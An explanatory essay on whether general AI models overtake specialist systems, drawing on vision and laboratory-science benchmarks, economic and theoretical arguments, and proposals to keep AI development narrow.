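Comparing a single pair of models is weak evidence about a whole field. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (September 2026), Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues tested six general models on 34 visual capabilities, using 55 benchmarks. They reported that GPT-6 Astra was the best of the six on most of the benchmarks, including all those in the table. They compared its scores with the strongest earlier results they could find, which came from dedicated models for the benchmarks in the table.

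| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Dedicated model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects and drawing boxes around them | 89.1 | 78.4 |
| Segmentation, or marking an object's exact area | 81.3 | 77.0 |
| Locating the joints of a human body | 75.2 | 83.6 |
| Segmentation throughout a video | 84.5 | 91.0 |
| Estimating depth (error, lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Reconstructing a scene in 3D (error, lower is better) | 1.40 | 0.61 |
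| Restoring damaged images | 17.7 dB | 30.7 dB |
| Locating objects in satellite images | 26.4 | 75.5 |
| Identifying cells and tissue under a microscope | 23.8 | 57.1 |

Rasheed and colleagues conclude that general models do best when a task depends on understanding what is in an image, and worse when the answer has to be an exact measurement or a faithful copy.

In object detection, a predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. A box 100 pixels wide could be 33 pixels too far to the left and still count. A model that recognises every object but places the boxes only roughly can therefore get a very high score.

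Image restoration is much less forgiving, because it compares the result with the original pixel by pixel. The score, called the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / e)

where 255 is the maximum brightness of a pixel and e is the typical error (the root mean square). A score of 17.7 decibels corresponds to an error of about 33 brightness levels, and 30.7 to an error of about 7.

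Even so, the general models' restored pictures can look convincing. When Astra was used to brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley, four pins became five, pins appeared in an empty lane, and the writing on a banner changed. Astra passes instructions to a separate image model, which draws the picture, so some of the fault may lie with that model. Invented details like these could be dangerous in a medical scan.

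The distinction between meaning and measurement doesn't explain every result. Astra could often find a cell's nucleus and trace its outline accurately. It failed at naming the type of nucleus, which is a question of meaning but requires rare expert knowledge. General models might therefore improve a lot at pathology if developers trained them on more labelled slides, much as Intern-S1-Pro benefited from biological data.

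#### Which models Astra beat

Some of the reference scores came from older general models. Astra scored 73.8 at finding a described object in a 3D scene, against 46.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the paper's text describes this as outperforming "the specialist". Astra also beat GPT-5.6 Sol at understanding medical images, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.4 at reasoning about satellite images. These results show progress among general models, but they can't show whether general models have overtaken specialists.

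Some of the dedicated models were also old. Astra led by 14.5 points at locating organs and other structures in 3D medical scans, but the dedicated model it was compared with was built on Llama 2, a small language model from 2023. The object detection and segmentation results are stronger evidence that a general model has overtaken specialists.

Other general models were often much weaker than Astra. Only Astra and Qwen 3.8-Max beat the dedicated object detector's 78.4, and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 31.1. In video segmentation, Astra was 6.5 points behind the specialist in the main results but nearly 27 points ahead of the next general model. General models had evidently been improving fast at this task, and the remaining gap may not last. In image restoration, by contrast, all the general models tested scored between 17.2 and 17.7, which suggests a shared problem.

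#### Adding tools and thinking time

Rasheed and colleagues also tested whether extra reasoning or specialist tools could close the gaps. Extra reasoning brought Astra up to specialist level in 3D object detection, where it could already recognise objects but needed more reasoning to estimate their position and size. It also improved segmentation, though the gains soon levelled off. The highest reasoning setting cost up to 13 times as much, sometimes for a tiny improvement.

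Using tools was often cheaper, adding 4% to 20% to the cost in the tests of counting and reading text. Specialist models were useful tools for some tasks. A segmentation model could pick out objects for the general model to count, a depth model could help it compare distances, and dedicated models greatly improved its ability to locate things in satellite images.

With such tools, a general model can handle the user's request and leave the precise measurement to a specialist model. The specialist then becomes part of the general model instead of competing with it. This could help or hurt developers who build only specialists, since their products stay in use but someone else owns the system that customers deal with.

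The study doesn't compare what Astra and the dedicated models cost to run. A small object detector can process live video on a single graphics card. A factory that needs to check thousands of parts an hour might keep its dedicated model even if Astra were more accurate.

### Reading experimental evidence

General models also have trouble with exact measurement in laboratory science. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SEE, a benchmark of 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. Most questions require the model to interpret experimental evidence, such as a spectrum or a microscope image, without concluding more than the evidence supports.

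The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, compared with 25.0% for the four science models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best with 54.9%. The best science model, Intern-S2 Preview-397B, reached 29.0%, ahead of several general models.

This is weak evidence about specialisation. All four science models belong to the Intern family, so the comparison is largely between one family and the rest of the industry. Han and colleagues point out that it doesn't separate specialisation from differences in size, training or settings. They work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among the general models tested, though none of those came first.

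One of the four science models is Intern-S1-Pro, the general model that won the comparison with Biology-Instruction. It can be classified either way because it is more general than a model for biological sequences but more specialised than Gemini. As a result, its success in one study is counted in favour of general models, and its failure in the other is counted against specialised ones. A fairer reading of both studies is that size and broad training help, and that extra scientific training doesn't make up for a weaker base model.

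Han and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes by cause. The most common cause was imprecise reading of images, which accounted for a third of a typical model's errors. A model might use the right method for a standard curve, which converts an instrument's reading into a concentration, and still get the answer wrong because it misread the graph. About a fifth of the errors came from relying on what is usually true instead of what the image showed.

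The researchers repeated the questions without the images to test how much the models relied on them. Accuracy fell by an average of 14.5 percentage points, but only 9.2% of responses included a statement that the necessary evidence was missing. The instructions asked for an answer, which may have made such statements less common.

All eleven models tested with ordinary tools did somewhat better. Each could search the web, and ten could also write and run code, for example to measure something in an image. Qwen3.8 Flash gained the most, rising from 36.6% to 45.5%, while Gemini 4 Argon rose only to 56.1%. The researchers attributed 708 corrected answers to the tools, but also 250 new mistakes, often because a model poorly combined what it had found with the original evidence. No model had a specialist scientific tool, so the test doesn't show whether one would have helped more.

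### Protein structure and weather forecasting

Specialists probably still lead in predicting protein structures and forecasting the weather, but none of the studies described so far compares a general language model with AlphaFold or a leading weather model. They therefore can't show how large the specialists' lead is, or whether it still exists. The protein tasks in *Intern-S1-Pro* require a single value or category, such as a protein's brightness or function. The vision study covers neither field, and SEE consists of short-answer questions about experiments.

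The specialists' position depends partly on the kind of data they use. AlphaFold starts with a protein's sequence of amino acids, the units that make up its chain, and compares it with related sequences from other organisms. If two distant parts of the chain tend to change together, they probably touch when the protein folds. Weather models start from measurements of the atmosphere at points all over the globe. A language model can receive such data as text or as a picture, but the conversion may lose important detail.

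*Intern-S1-Pro* gives some evidence of this problem with other scientific signals, such as recordings of brain activity and animal calls. It compares Intern-S1-Pro, which has a component for processing signals, with general models that received the same signals as text or images. Intern-S1-Pro did best on all nine tasks. It scored 99.5 on one, against 72.5 for the best general model, but led only 65.6 to 64.1 on another. The general models were fairly old or small, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so current ones might do better.

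Training data alone doesn't give specialist systems a lasting advantage. AlphaFold learned mainly from a public archive of measured protein structures, and many AI weather models learn from a public reconstruction of past weather. Developers of general models could train on both, as Shanghai AI Laboratory did with Biology-Instruction's data.

The form of the answer is a greater obstacle. A protein of 300 amino acids has roughly 2,400 atoms, not counting hydrogen, and each needs three coordinates. That makes about 7,200 numbers that have to fit together precisely. A weather forecast is far larger. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, predicts 227 quantities at each of about a million points on the globe. One step, covering six hours, therefore contains

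227 × 1,038,240 ≈ 236 million numbers

A language model writing 100 numbers a second would need 27 days to write out a single step of a GraphCast weather forecast. GraphCast produces the whole ten-day forecast in under a minute on one TPU.

A general model could write code to produce a weather map instead of writing every number itself, as some models in the vision study did to generate a complete depth map. But the code would still need a good way to predict the weather, and depth was one of the tasks on which general models trailed.

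Specialists also have an advantage in price and speed. Anyone can look up AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million proteins for free, so a general model would be worth paying for only if it were clearly more accurate or useful for new kinds of question. A weather service that runs many forecasts a day would find it hard to replace a specialist that produces each one in a minute.

General models may be more useful for the work before and after a prediction, such as choosing which proteins to study or explaining a forecast to a farmer. They can also run AlphaFold or a weather model as a tool, just as Astra can use a dedicated depth model. The user would then deal only with the general model, but the prediction would still come from the specialist model.

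## Arguments about why general systems overtake specialists, and why they may not

For most tasks, nobody has compared a general model with a specialist, so a forecast has to rely on explaining why one kind of system wins. Advocates of general systems point to growing computation, skills that carry over between tasks, and the savings from training one model for many uses. Advocates of specialists reply that no method is best at everything and that limited resources achieve more when focused on one task.

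### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued as follows:

1. The cost of computation keeps falling exponentially.
2. Search and learning can make use of almost any amount of computation.
3. Built-in human knowledge helps at first, but the benefit levels off, and it tends to complicate a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use.
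4. So in the long run, general methods based on search and learning win by a large margin.

Sutton draws his evidence from speech recognition and computer vision as well as chess and Go. In a 1970s speech competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. Sutton thinks researchers keep making the mistake of building in human knowledge because they work as if the available computation were constant. That is nearly true over a single project, where adding knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system.

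Sutton uses "general" to describe methods rather than models. One of his main examples, the machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran on special hardware and played only chess.

Sutton's argument fits AlphaZero's matches well. It also fits OpenAI's programming models, where o3 learned to check its own work within months of OpenAI designing a contest strategy by hand for o1-ioi. Even Stockfish's return to the top partly supports Sutton, because its developers replaced hand-written scoring with a learned network. They have since put some chess knowledge back, but championship organisers fix the time limits and hardware, and Sutton agrees that knowledge helps when computation can't grow.

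The bitter lesson can't explain why Gemini overtook AlphaProof, because AlphaProof already relied on search and learning. Goldfeder and colleagues can therefore accept the lesson and still favour specialists. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a program that predicts protein shapes, but they think the program will still benefit from working only on proteins.

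### Transfer between tasks

The case for general models depends on learning from one task helping with another. In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished two approaches. In task-based AI, developers optimise a system for each task separately, much as engineers design a separate appliance for each use of electricity. In generalisation-based AI, a system handles new tasks with little or no specific training because of what it learned on others. GPT-2, an early language model, learned only to predict the next word, yet set records on many other language tasks.

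Ngo's argument for the generalisation-based approach runs roughly like this:

1. Some valuable tasks offer too little data to train on directly. There are few chief executives to learn from, for example, and nobody can simulate a company along with its rivals, its staff and the government.
2. Skills such as planning and abstraction, learned where data is plentiful, carry over to tasks where it is scarce.
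3. So general systems will master those tasks first.

The second premise is modelled on people, some of whom run companies well even though neither evolution nor childhood trained them to do it. Ngo expected the task-based approach to achieve a lot where data is plentiful. He was confident that it would produce superhuman self-driving cars first, and thought it might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics.

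In mathematics, however, general models overtook most specialist systems, even though the specialists could use Lean to check as many practice proofs as they wrote. Transfer may be part of the reason, because writing Lean proofs takes both mathematics and programming, and general models had learned a lot of both. But their developers also trained them heavily on mathematics, and none of the studies described so far tested a model that had learned mathematics without programming.

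Skills can also transfer surprisingly poorly between domains. Using Lean, GPT-5.5 proved nearly all the Putnam problems in PutnamBench, but its chess rating was that of a casual player. On biological sequences, other general models did far worse than Intern-S1-Pro, which had trained on such data. Learning several tasks can even make a model worse at one of them, as happened with UniZero in the Atari game Seaquest.

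### Sharing the cost of training

The economic argument holds even without transfer between tasks. A developer can spread the one-off expense of training a general model over all its uses, but has to recover the whole cost of a specialist from one task.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a general model costs $1 billion to train and serves 1,000 tasks, or $1 million per task, while a specialist costs $5 million. The general model is $4 million ahead on each task. But it is also much larger, so each answer might cost one cent, compared with a hundredth of a cent for the specialist. The specialist makes up the difference after

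$4,000,000 / ($0.01 − $0.0001) ≈ 404 million answers

Specialist systems are therefore worthwhile for tasks repeated an enormous number of times. If each chess position counts as an answer, Stockfish produces 404 million answers in about eight seconds. Hard mathematical problems come up much less often, so the amount of computation each answer takes matters less.

A company that already has a general model has even less reason to build a specialist, because it has already paid for the training. However, developers of specialists can also save money by reusing existing models and data. Nvidia built its competitive-programming models from general models, and Stockfish's developers got billions of training positions from Leela for free.

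### When a generalist loses nothing

Breadth may still reduce accuracy, although Dalla Riva (2026) proved in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* that under certain conditions it does not.

The theorem concerns which things in the world a language model can tell apart. If two medicines have the same dose but different side effects, a model that only answers questions about doses can treat them as one medicine without making any extra mistakes. But if only one of them causes drowsiness, a model that treats them as one can do no better than 50:50 when asked about drowsiness.

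The excess of a model θ on a task t is the extra prediction error that comes from merging things the task distinguishes:

Δₜ(θ) = L*ₜ(θ) − Hₜ(Y | C, W)

Here L* is the lowest average error possible with the distinctions the model keeps. H is the error that would remain even with full knowledge of the state of the world, W, because W and the preceding text, C, don't completely determine the next word, Y.

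Dalla Riva proves that if a generalist has zero excess on an equal mixture of several tasks, it has zero excess on each task. Excess can't be negative, so a positive excess on any one task would raise the average above zero. No specialist can therefore beat that generalist, even on the specialist's own task.

A specialist can do worse elsewhere. If it merges two states, w₁ and w₂, that another task distinguishes, its excess on that task is at least

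(π(w₁) + π(w₂)) × JS

where π is the probability of each state and JS, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how differently the text continues in the two. Suppose the two medicines are equally common and together make up a tenth of all cases, and every question is about drowsiness. JS is then 1 bit, and the excess is at least 0.1 bits per answer.

The theorem needs strong assumptions:

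- The world has a finite number of relevant states.
- The model's weights stay frozen, so nobody adapts it separately to each task.
- The model makes the best possible use of the distinctions it keeps.
- The generalist already has zero excess on the mixture, so it must have enough capacity to keep every distinction that any of the tasks requires.

The theorem depends mostly on the last assumption. Dalla Riva also shows that if no model of a given type can keep all the distinctions, some loss is unavoidable. How well real models use the distinctions they keep remains an open problem. Even when every assumption holds, the generalist only matches each specialist on that specialist's task, and the theorem doesn't cover cost, speed or whether training would ever produce such a model.

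Another result in the same paper helps to explain why a generalist might fall behind. If keeping distinctions has a price, a model should separate two groups of states only when

JS > β · h(λ)

where β is the price of complexity and h(λ) is the complexity that the split adds, which is 1 bit for two equally common groups. Suppose that telling two equally common types of cell apart is worth 0.2 bits in pathology and nothing in any other task. In an equal mixture of 1,000 tasks, it is worth only 0.0002 bits. At a price of 0.001, a pathology specialist would keep the distinction and a generalist would drop it. Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly, but the example fits GPT-6 Astra's trouble with naming types of cell nucleus.

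According to *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026), a general model not trained to focus on particular tasks tends to represent each task with more variables than the task involves, and may mix relevant variables with irrelevant ones. A specialist could therefore be just as accurate with a smaller network.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Critics of general AI often cite a result about search from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Take a finite set of points and a finite set of possible scores. A problem is a function f that gives each point a score. An algorithm tests points one at a time, looking for a high score, and never tests the same point twice. For any two such algorithms, a and b, and any number of tests, m,

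Σ P(scores seen | f, m, a) = Σ P(scores seen | f, m, b)

where each sum runs over every possible function f. So if all functions are equally likely, all algorithms do equally well on average. Even hill-climbing, which keeps moving towards better scores, does no better than blind random search, as *Evolutionary Automata and Deep Evolutionary Computation* (2024) points out.

If each of three points can score 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions. Whichever two points an algorithm tests, it finds only zeros in two of these functions and at least one 1 in the other six. Choosing the second point based on the first score doesn't change these counts.

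But the theorem counts every function equally, and most functions have no pattern. If the scores never fall from left to right, only 000, 001, 011 and 111 remain. An algorithm that starts on the right then finds a 1 on its first try in three of the four functions, while one that starts on the left does so in only one.

Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all algorithms tie on average over a set of functions if and only if the functions are equally likely and the set is "closed under permutation". By Streeter's definition, a set is closed under permutation if shuffling any member function's scores among the points always gives a function in the set. The set of four fails this test, because shuffling 001 can give 100. In the three-point example, only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets pass. Igel and Toussaint add that the kinds of problem people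 meet in practice are unlikely to pass. According to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), such results hardly exist for functions of real numbers.

Chess, protein folding and Olympiad mathematics are full of patterns, so the no free lunch theorem gives no reason to expect a specialist to win at any of them. Wolpert and Macready, who proved the theorem, drew the more modest conclusion in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* that a method must use knowledge of its problem to beat random search. AlphaZero got that knowledge by playing games, and language models get it from text.

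### Concentrating finite resources

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, cite the no-free-lunch theorem, but their best argument doesn't need it:

1. Every developer has limited computation, and every model has limited capacity.
2. Resources that go to one task are mostly lost to the others, and tasks can interfere with one another.
3. Competition rewards the system that does each task best.
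4. So specialists will win, task by task.

They doubt that an AI that also has to fold laundry would predict protein structures as well as a specialist system. They compare it to an organism that can live in many environments but isn't ideally suited to any of them.

How far this holds depends on how much training is useful for more than one task. As a rough model, suppose that a fraction s of a general model's training helps with every task and the rest divides equally among n tasks. If the developer spends G on training, the amount that benefits each task is

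G × (s + (1 − s) / n)

If a general model is trained on 100 tasks and training on one doesn't help with any other, each task benefits from only 1% of the training budget, so the developer needs 100 times a specialist's budget to match the specialist. If 30% of the training helps with every task and the rest is divided equally among them, each task benefits from 30.7% of the budget, and about 3.3 times a specialist's budget is enough. The developers of the leading general models probably outspent most specialists by more than this second ratio.

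Nvidia's programming results are consistent with this, because contest training made a small model better than a much larger general model, but not better than the best general models.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a general model might match the specialist if it specialises internally, for example by routing different inputs to different parts of its network. Many large language models do this, as does ScaleZero. This exception makes the argument hard to refute, because supporters can credit any general model's victory to its specialised parts. It also removes much of the argument's practical importance, since customers would still be choosing one general model over many separate specialists.

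#### Whether people are general

LeCun said more bluntly on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people only seem general, and that they are terrible at chess compared with machines. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported.

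Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and so could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

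Both sides may well be right, but neither point helps much in predicting whether a general or a specialist system will do better at a particular task. A laptop is also a general-purpose computer, but it can't play chess until somebody installs a chess program. People and language models would fail at almost all conceivable problems, but this hardly matters because nobody needs most of those problems solved.

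### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson had an older dispute about whether a single general AI system could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge of each field and on specialised components from many companies.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. The program had a simpler design than its predecessors, discarded centuries of human knowledge of Go, and played better. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being far stronger than any human. A single laboratory had done this without a market of suppliers. Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo wasn't general.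 But he didn't think progress in Go should have looked like this if AI had to advance slowly, one field at a time.

Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple tool. Computers had long beaten people at narrow jobs such as sorting lists, and most useful software combines many simple tools in complicated ways. Hanson was concerned with how fast one system could improve across tasks as varied as those in the world economy, and he thought success at one game was little evidence about that. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

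Hanson was right that AlphaGo Zero was a narrow success, and its successors have mostly needed a separate network for each task. One reader of his reply suggested that AI systems that kept gaining abilities without becoming more complex would be better evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Language models have since provided much of that evidence, because training one basic design to predict text gave it some ability in hundreds of fields. Hanson's estimate of centuries now looks far too long.

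But in chess and mathematics, no developer has stayed far ahead of the others for long. OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek all reached Olympiad gold level within a few months. Stockfish's developers built its lead using a kind of network invented for shogi, training data from its main rival and volunteers' computers. That is much closer to the trade in components that Hanson expected.

### When each side predicts correctly

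These arguments hold under different conditions, so they conflict less than they seem to. The table compares four of those conditions in chess since 2020 and at the 2025 Olympiad.

| Condition | Favours general systems | Favours specialists | Chess | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | The general side has far more | Both sides have similar amounts, or little | Organisers fix the hardware | Developers of general models could spend heavily |
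| Checking answers | Slow, so broad knowledge matters more | Cheap, so a specialist can practise alone | The rules decide every game | Lean checks formal proofs, but prose needs graders |
| Form of the data | Text, or a mixture of kinds | A fixed format that suits a special design | Pieces on 64 squares | Problems and proofs in prose |
| Speed and precision | Minutes or hours are acceptable | Each answer must be very fast or exact | Millions of positions a second | 4.5 hours a session |

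Speed probably matters most in chess. A language model that uses 30 billion parameters for each word does about 30 billion multiplications per word. The later layers of Stockfish's 2020 network needed about 17,000 multiplications to score a position, so the arithmetic for one word would be enough for nearly 1.8 million positions. AlphaZero's advantage over Stockfish was that it judged positions better, and its method lost most of that advantage once Stockfish had a fast learned network.

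At the Olympiad, a few good ideas helped more than millions of quick evaluations. The problems were written in ordinary language, which Gemini could process and AlphaProof couldn't, and the leading companies could afford hours of computation on each one.

How easily answers can be checked is the least reliable guide of the four. Easy checking helped specialists get ahead, since AlphaZero could learn from the rules of chess and AlphaProof from the proof checker Lean. But general models can use the same checkers, as they now do with Lean. Easy checking therefore seems to predict where specialists will succeed early, but not whether they will stay ahead.

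Four conditions can easily be made to fit two cases, so other fields provide a fairer test. If the conditions are right, specialists should stay ahead of general models in weather forecasting, where a single forecast step contains hundreds of millions of numbers. General models should catch up in pathology if developers train them for it. A general model that forecast the weather as well as GraphCast, at a similar price and without running a similar program, would be strong evidence against this account.

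## Whether a narrow-AI path could stay competitive

A developer that built only specialist systems could do well in a field such as weather forecasting, as long as general models lag in it. Several writers have proposed a similar approach for the whole AI industry, hoping to keep most of AI's benefits without building systems that can do everything. They disagree about whether specialists would win customers on merit or would need a law restricting general systems.

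### What the proposals would permit

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that narrow AI could compete on its merits. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or steering a car. Drexler calls this Comprehensive AI Services. Some services develop new ones, so the collection could eventually take on almost any task, although no single system would need to.

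Drexler argues that buyers want particular results and that no single service needs every ability, so a self-directed agent that could do everything would offer "no compelling value". Engineers already build software from separate components, and he thinks they could follow guidelines favouring services without slowing down. He would not ban anything, so his proposal depends on the market. If customers prefer one agent for everything, guidelines won't stop somebody from selling it.

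Drexler partly concedes this. He expects developers to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) "unless actively prevented", because so many people want to, and says that good AI services would make AGI easier to build. He also thinks people may well build agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible. An agent that reliably made money would be worth a great deal to its owner, so the incentive to build one must be stronger than he suggests.

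Companies have sold plenty of AI services since 2019, but they have built many of them on a few general models instead of training a specialist for each. Numina's theorem prover, for example, is a set of tools attached to Anthropic's coding agent. Drexler's scheme allows this, since he accepts that a translation service can know a great deal about the world, but that means his services don't have to be narrow.

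In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes using law to keep developers from combining high capability, high autonomy and great generality in one system. The chapter *Engineering the future* describes what they could still build, which he calls Tool AI. He worries least about systems with only one of the three properties, such as AlphaGo (capability), a program that bids in auctions (autonomy) and a small language model (generality). Systems with two would need careful management. These include self-driving cars and very capable general models that only answer questions, so Aguirre's path isn't strictly narrow.

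To enforce this, Aguirre would cap the computation that goes into a model at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. He would also make the developers of any system with all three properties liable for the harm it does, even without proof that they had been careless. He believes the world would lose "surprisingly little", though he accepts that cures for diseases would take longer.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a stricter law because it thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all intellectual tasks, would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and require approval for those above 10²². MIRI's *Summary*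 (2026) lists medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation as narrow applications that would remain legal, which should cover systems like AlphaFold. The treaty's technical body could also authorise some specialised training runs.

Under the treaty, people could keep using existing general models, but developers couldn't train much better ones. Some familiar models took more computation to train than the treaty would allow. For example, training gpt-oss-120b, the free general model that Nvidia researchers used to reach gold level in the 2025 programming olympiad, took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

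A statement promoted by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 is far less detailed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Its supporters still want useful AI. In a comment published by the institute, Johnnie Moore, a signatory, called for rapidly developing tools that help cure diseases. SpaceDaily reported that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the news agency AFP that many people want powerful tools for science and medicine.

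| Proposal | Permits | Forbids | Must specialists win in the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI Services | Everything, with guidelines in favour of bounded services | Nothing | Yes |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Systems that lack high capability, autonomy or generality | Systems that combine all three, and training above 10²⁷ operations | No |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Existing models, narrow applications and smaller training runs | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | No |
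| Statement on Superintelligence | Anything short of superintelligence | Superintelligence, until both conditions hold | No |

A limit on computation is fairly easy to verify, but it doesn't separate general systems from narrow ones. It would stop a very large protein model unless the authorities made an exception, and it would let a small general model through. It also weakens with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After four years, a run of 10²⁴ operations could therefore achieve what would take

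3⁴ × 10²⁴ ≈ 8 × 10²⁵

operations today. For this reason they would also restrict research into better ways of training general models.

Under such a law, specialist systems wouldn't have to beat general ones, but people would have to give up whatever better general systems could have added. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty gives up some beneficial abilities and would be costly for industry. The greater the loss, the more tempting it is to cheat or to repeal the law. A country acting alone would also achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

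### Tools and agents

Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this kind of restraint is unstable. A tool, in this argument, only provides information, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route. An agent acts on its own conclusions, as a self-driving car does. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People want results more than advice. They want to arrive, and the route is only a means.
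2. If a person has to approve every action, that person becomes the slowest part of the process as the AI gets faster.
3. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which outside resources to use, so it will also become more intelligent than a tool.
4. People who use agents will therefore outcompete people who use tools.

Branwen illustrates the second step with chess. When people first teamed up with chess programs, strong players chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, many games were decided by the human partner's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can delay the use of agents, but expects the pressure to continue.

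Branwen offers a short proof of the third step. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and enough time to benefit from exploring. Recent results in mathematics support the conclusion, since Claude Opus 5 proved far more statements when it could use Lean's tools than when it could only write an answer.

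However, an agent doesn't have to be general. The version of AlphaZero trained for chess is a narrow agent, because it chooses its own moves but can only play chess. A language model that only answers questions is a general tool. Branwen's argument is therefore a serious problem for Aguirre, who wants people closely involved in what AI systems do, but much less of one for a developer of narrow agents such as self-driving cars, which Scher and colleagues would explicitly allow.

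The argument does count against narrow AI when the job is broad. An agent that runs a small business has to write letters, read contracts and fix the website. Companies have good reason to build such agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI companies are trying to make their models act more independently because it makes business sense and users want it.

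### The part of a job that specialists can't do

Branwen's point about the slowest step is an application of Amdahl's law, a formula that engineers use to work out how much a computer gains from speeding up one part of a program. For a job in two parts, the law is

speed-up = 1 / (p/s + (1 − p)/r)

where p is the share of the original time that the first part takes, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and r is how many times faster the rest becomes.

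Suppose a project needs 100 hours of work. Specialist systems can do 80 hours of it, and people have to do the other 20 hours of tasks, such as deciding what to study, reading the results and writing to suppliers. Even if the systems finish their part instantly, the project still takes 20 hours, so it can never be more than five times as fast.

Now suppose that the specialists are only ten times as fast as people, but a general system makes the rest of the work twice as fast. The two parts take 8 hours and 10 hours, so the project takes 18 hours, which is about 5.6 times as fast. Doubling the speed of the other work saves 10 hours, while going from these specialists to infinitely fast ones would save only 8.

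The result depends heavily on the share that specialists can do.

| Share specialists can do | Specialists 10 times as fast, people do the rest | Specialists infinitely fast, people do the rest | Specialists 10 times as fast, general system doubles the speed of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20.0 | 8.3 |

At these speeds, the project with a general system is faster than the one with perfect specialists only if the specialists' share is below five sixths, about 83%. Perfect specialists are an extreme assumption, though, and it is fairer to give both projects the same specialists. The project that can also use a general system is then faster in every row. This is the biggest problem for anyone who hopes specialists will win in the market, because users of general systems can usually buy the specialists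 too.

Amdahl's law can also exaggerate the advantage of general systems, because adding a second person can sometimes produce the same speedup. If two people split the remaining 20 hours of work evenly, they finish in ten, and the narrow project is also 5.6 times as fast. The wage bill is the same as for one person, provided the work divides neatly and a second qualified person is available.

Some of the remaining time may also be waiting time, which neither kind of AI can shorten. If 15 of the 20 hours are spent waiting for cells to grow, the general system can speed up only the other five. The project then takes 8 + 15 + 2.5 = 25.5 hours with it and 28 hours without it, so the speed-ups are 3.9 times and 3.6 times. In medicine, where trials can take years, a narrow path may therefore add less delay than the simple example suggests.

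Scientists have begun to notice these bottlenecks. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only 25% said it had shrunk. AI had made ideas easier to produce, and testing them had become the slow part. A general system that could only read and write would do little to speed up testing.

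### What supporters of narrow AI can answer

Many valuable goals are single tasks. Someone who wants tomorrow's temperature needs a forecast and little else, so a general system has hardly any other work to speed up. This argument is less convincing for proteins. A protein's structure is useful to a biologist, but finding it is only one step towards a medicine, and the other steps include reading papers, planning experiments and applying for approval.

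Specialist systems are also easier to test. A developer can compare AlphaFold's predictions with structures laboratories have measured, and has only one kind of error to look for. Nobody can list everything a general model might do. Drexler adds that developers can test each component of a larger system separately and have competing versions check one another's work.

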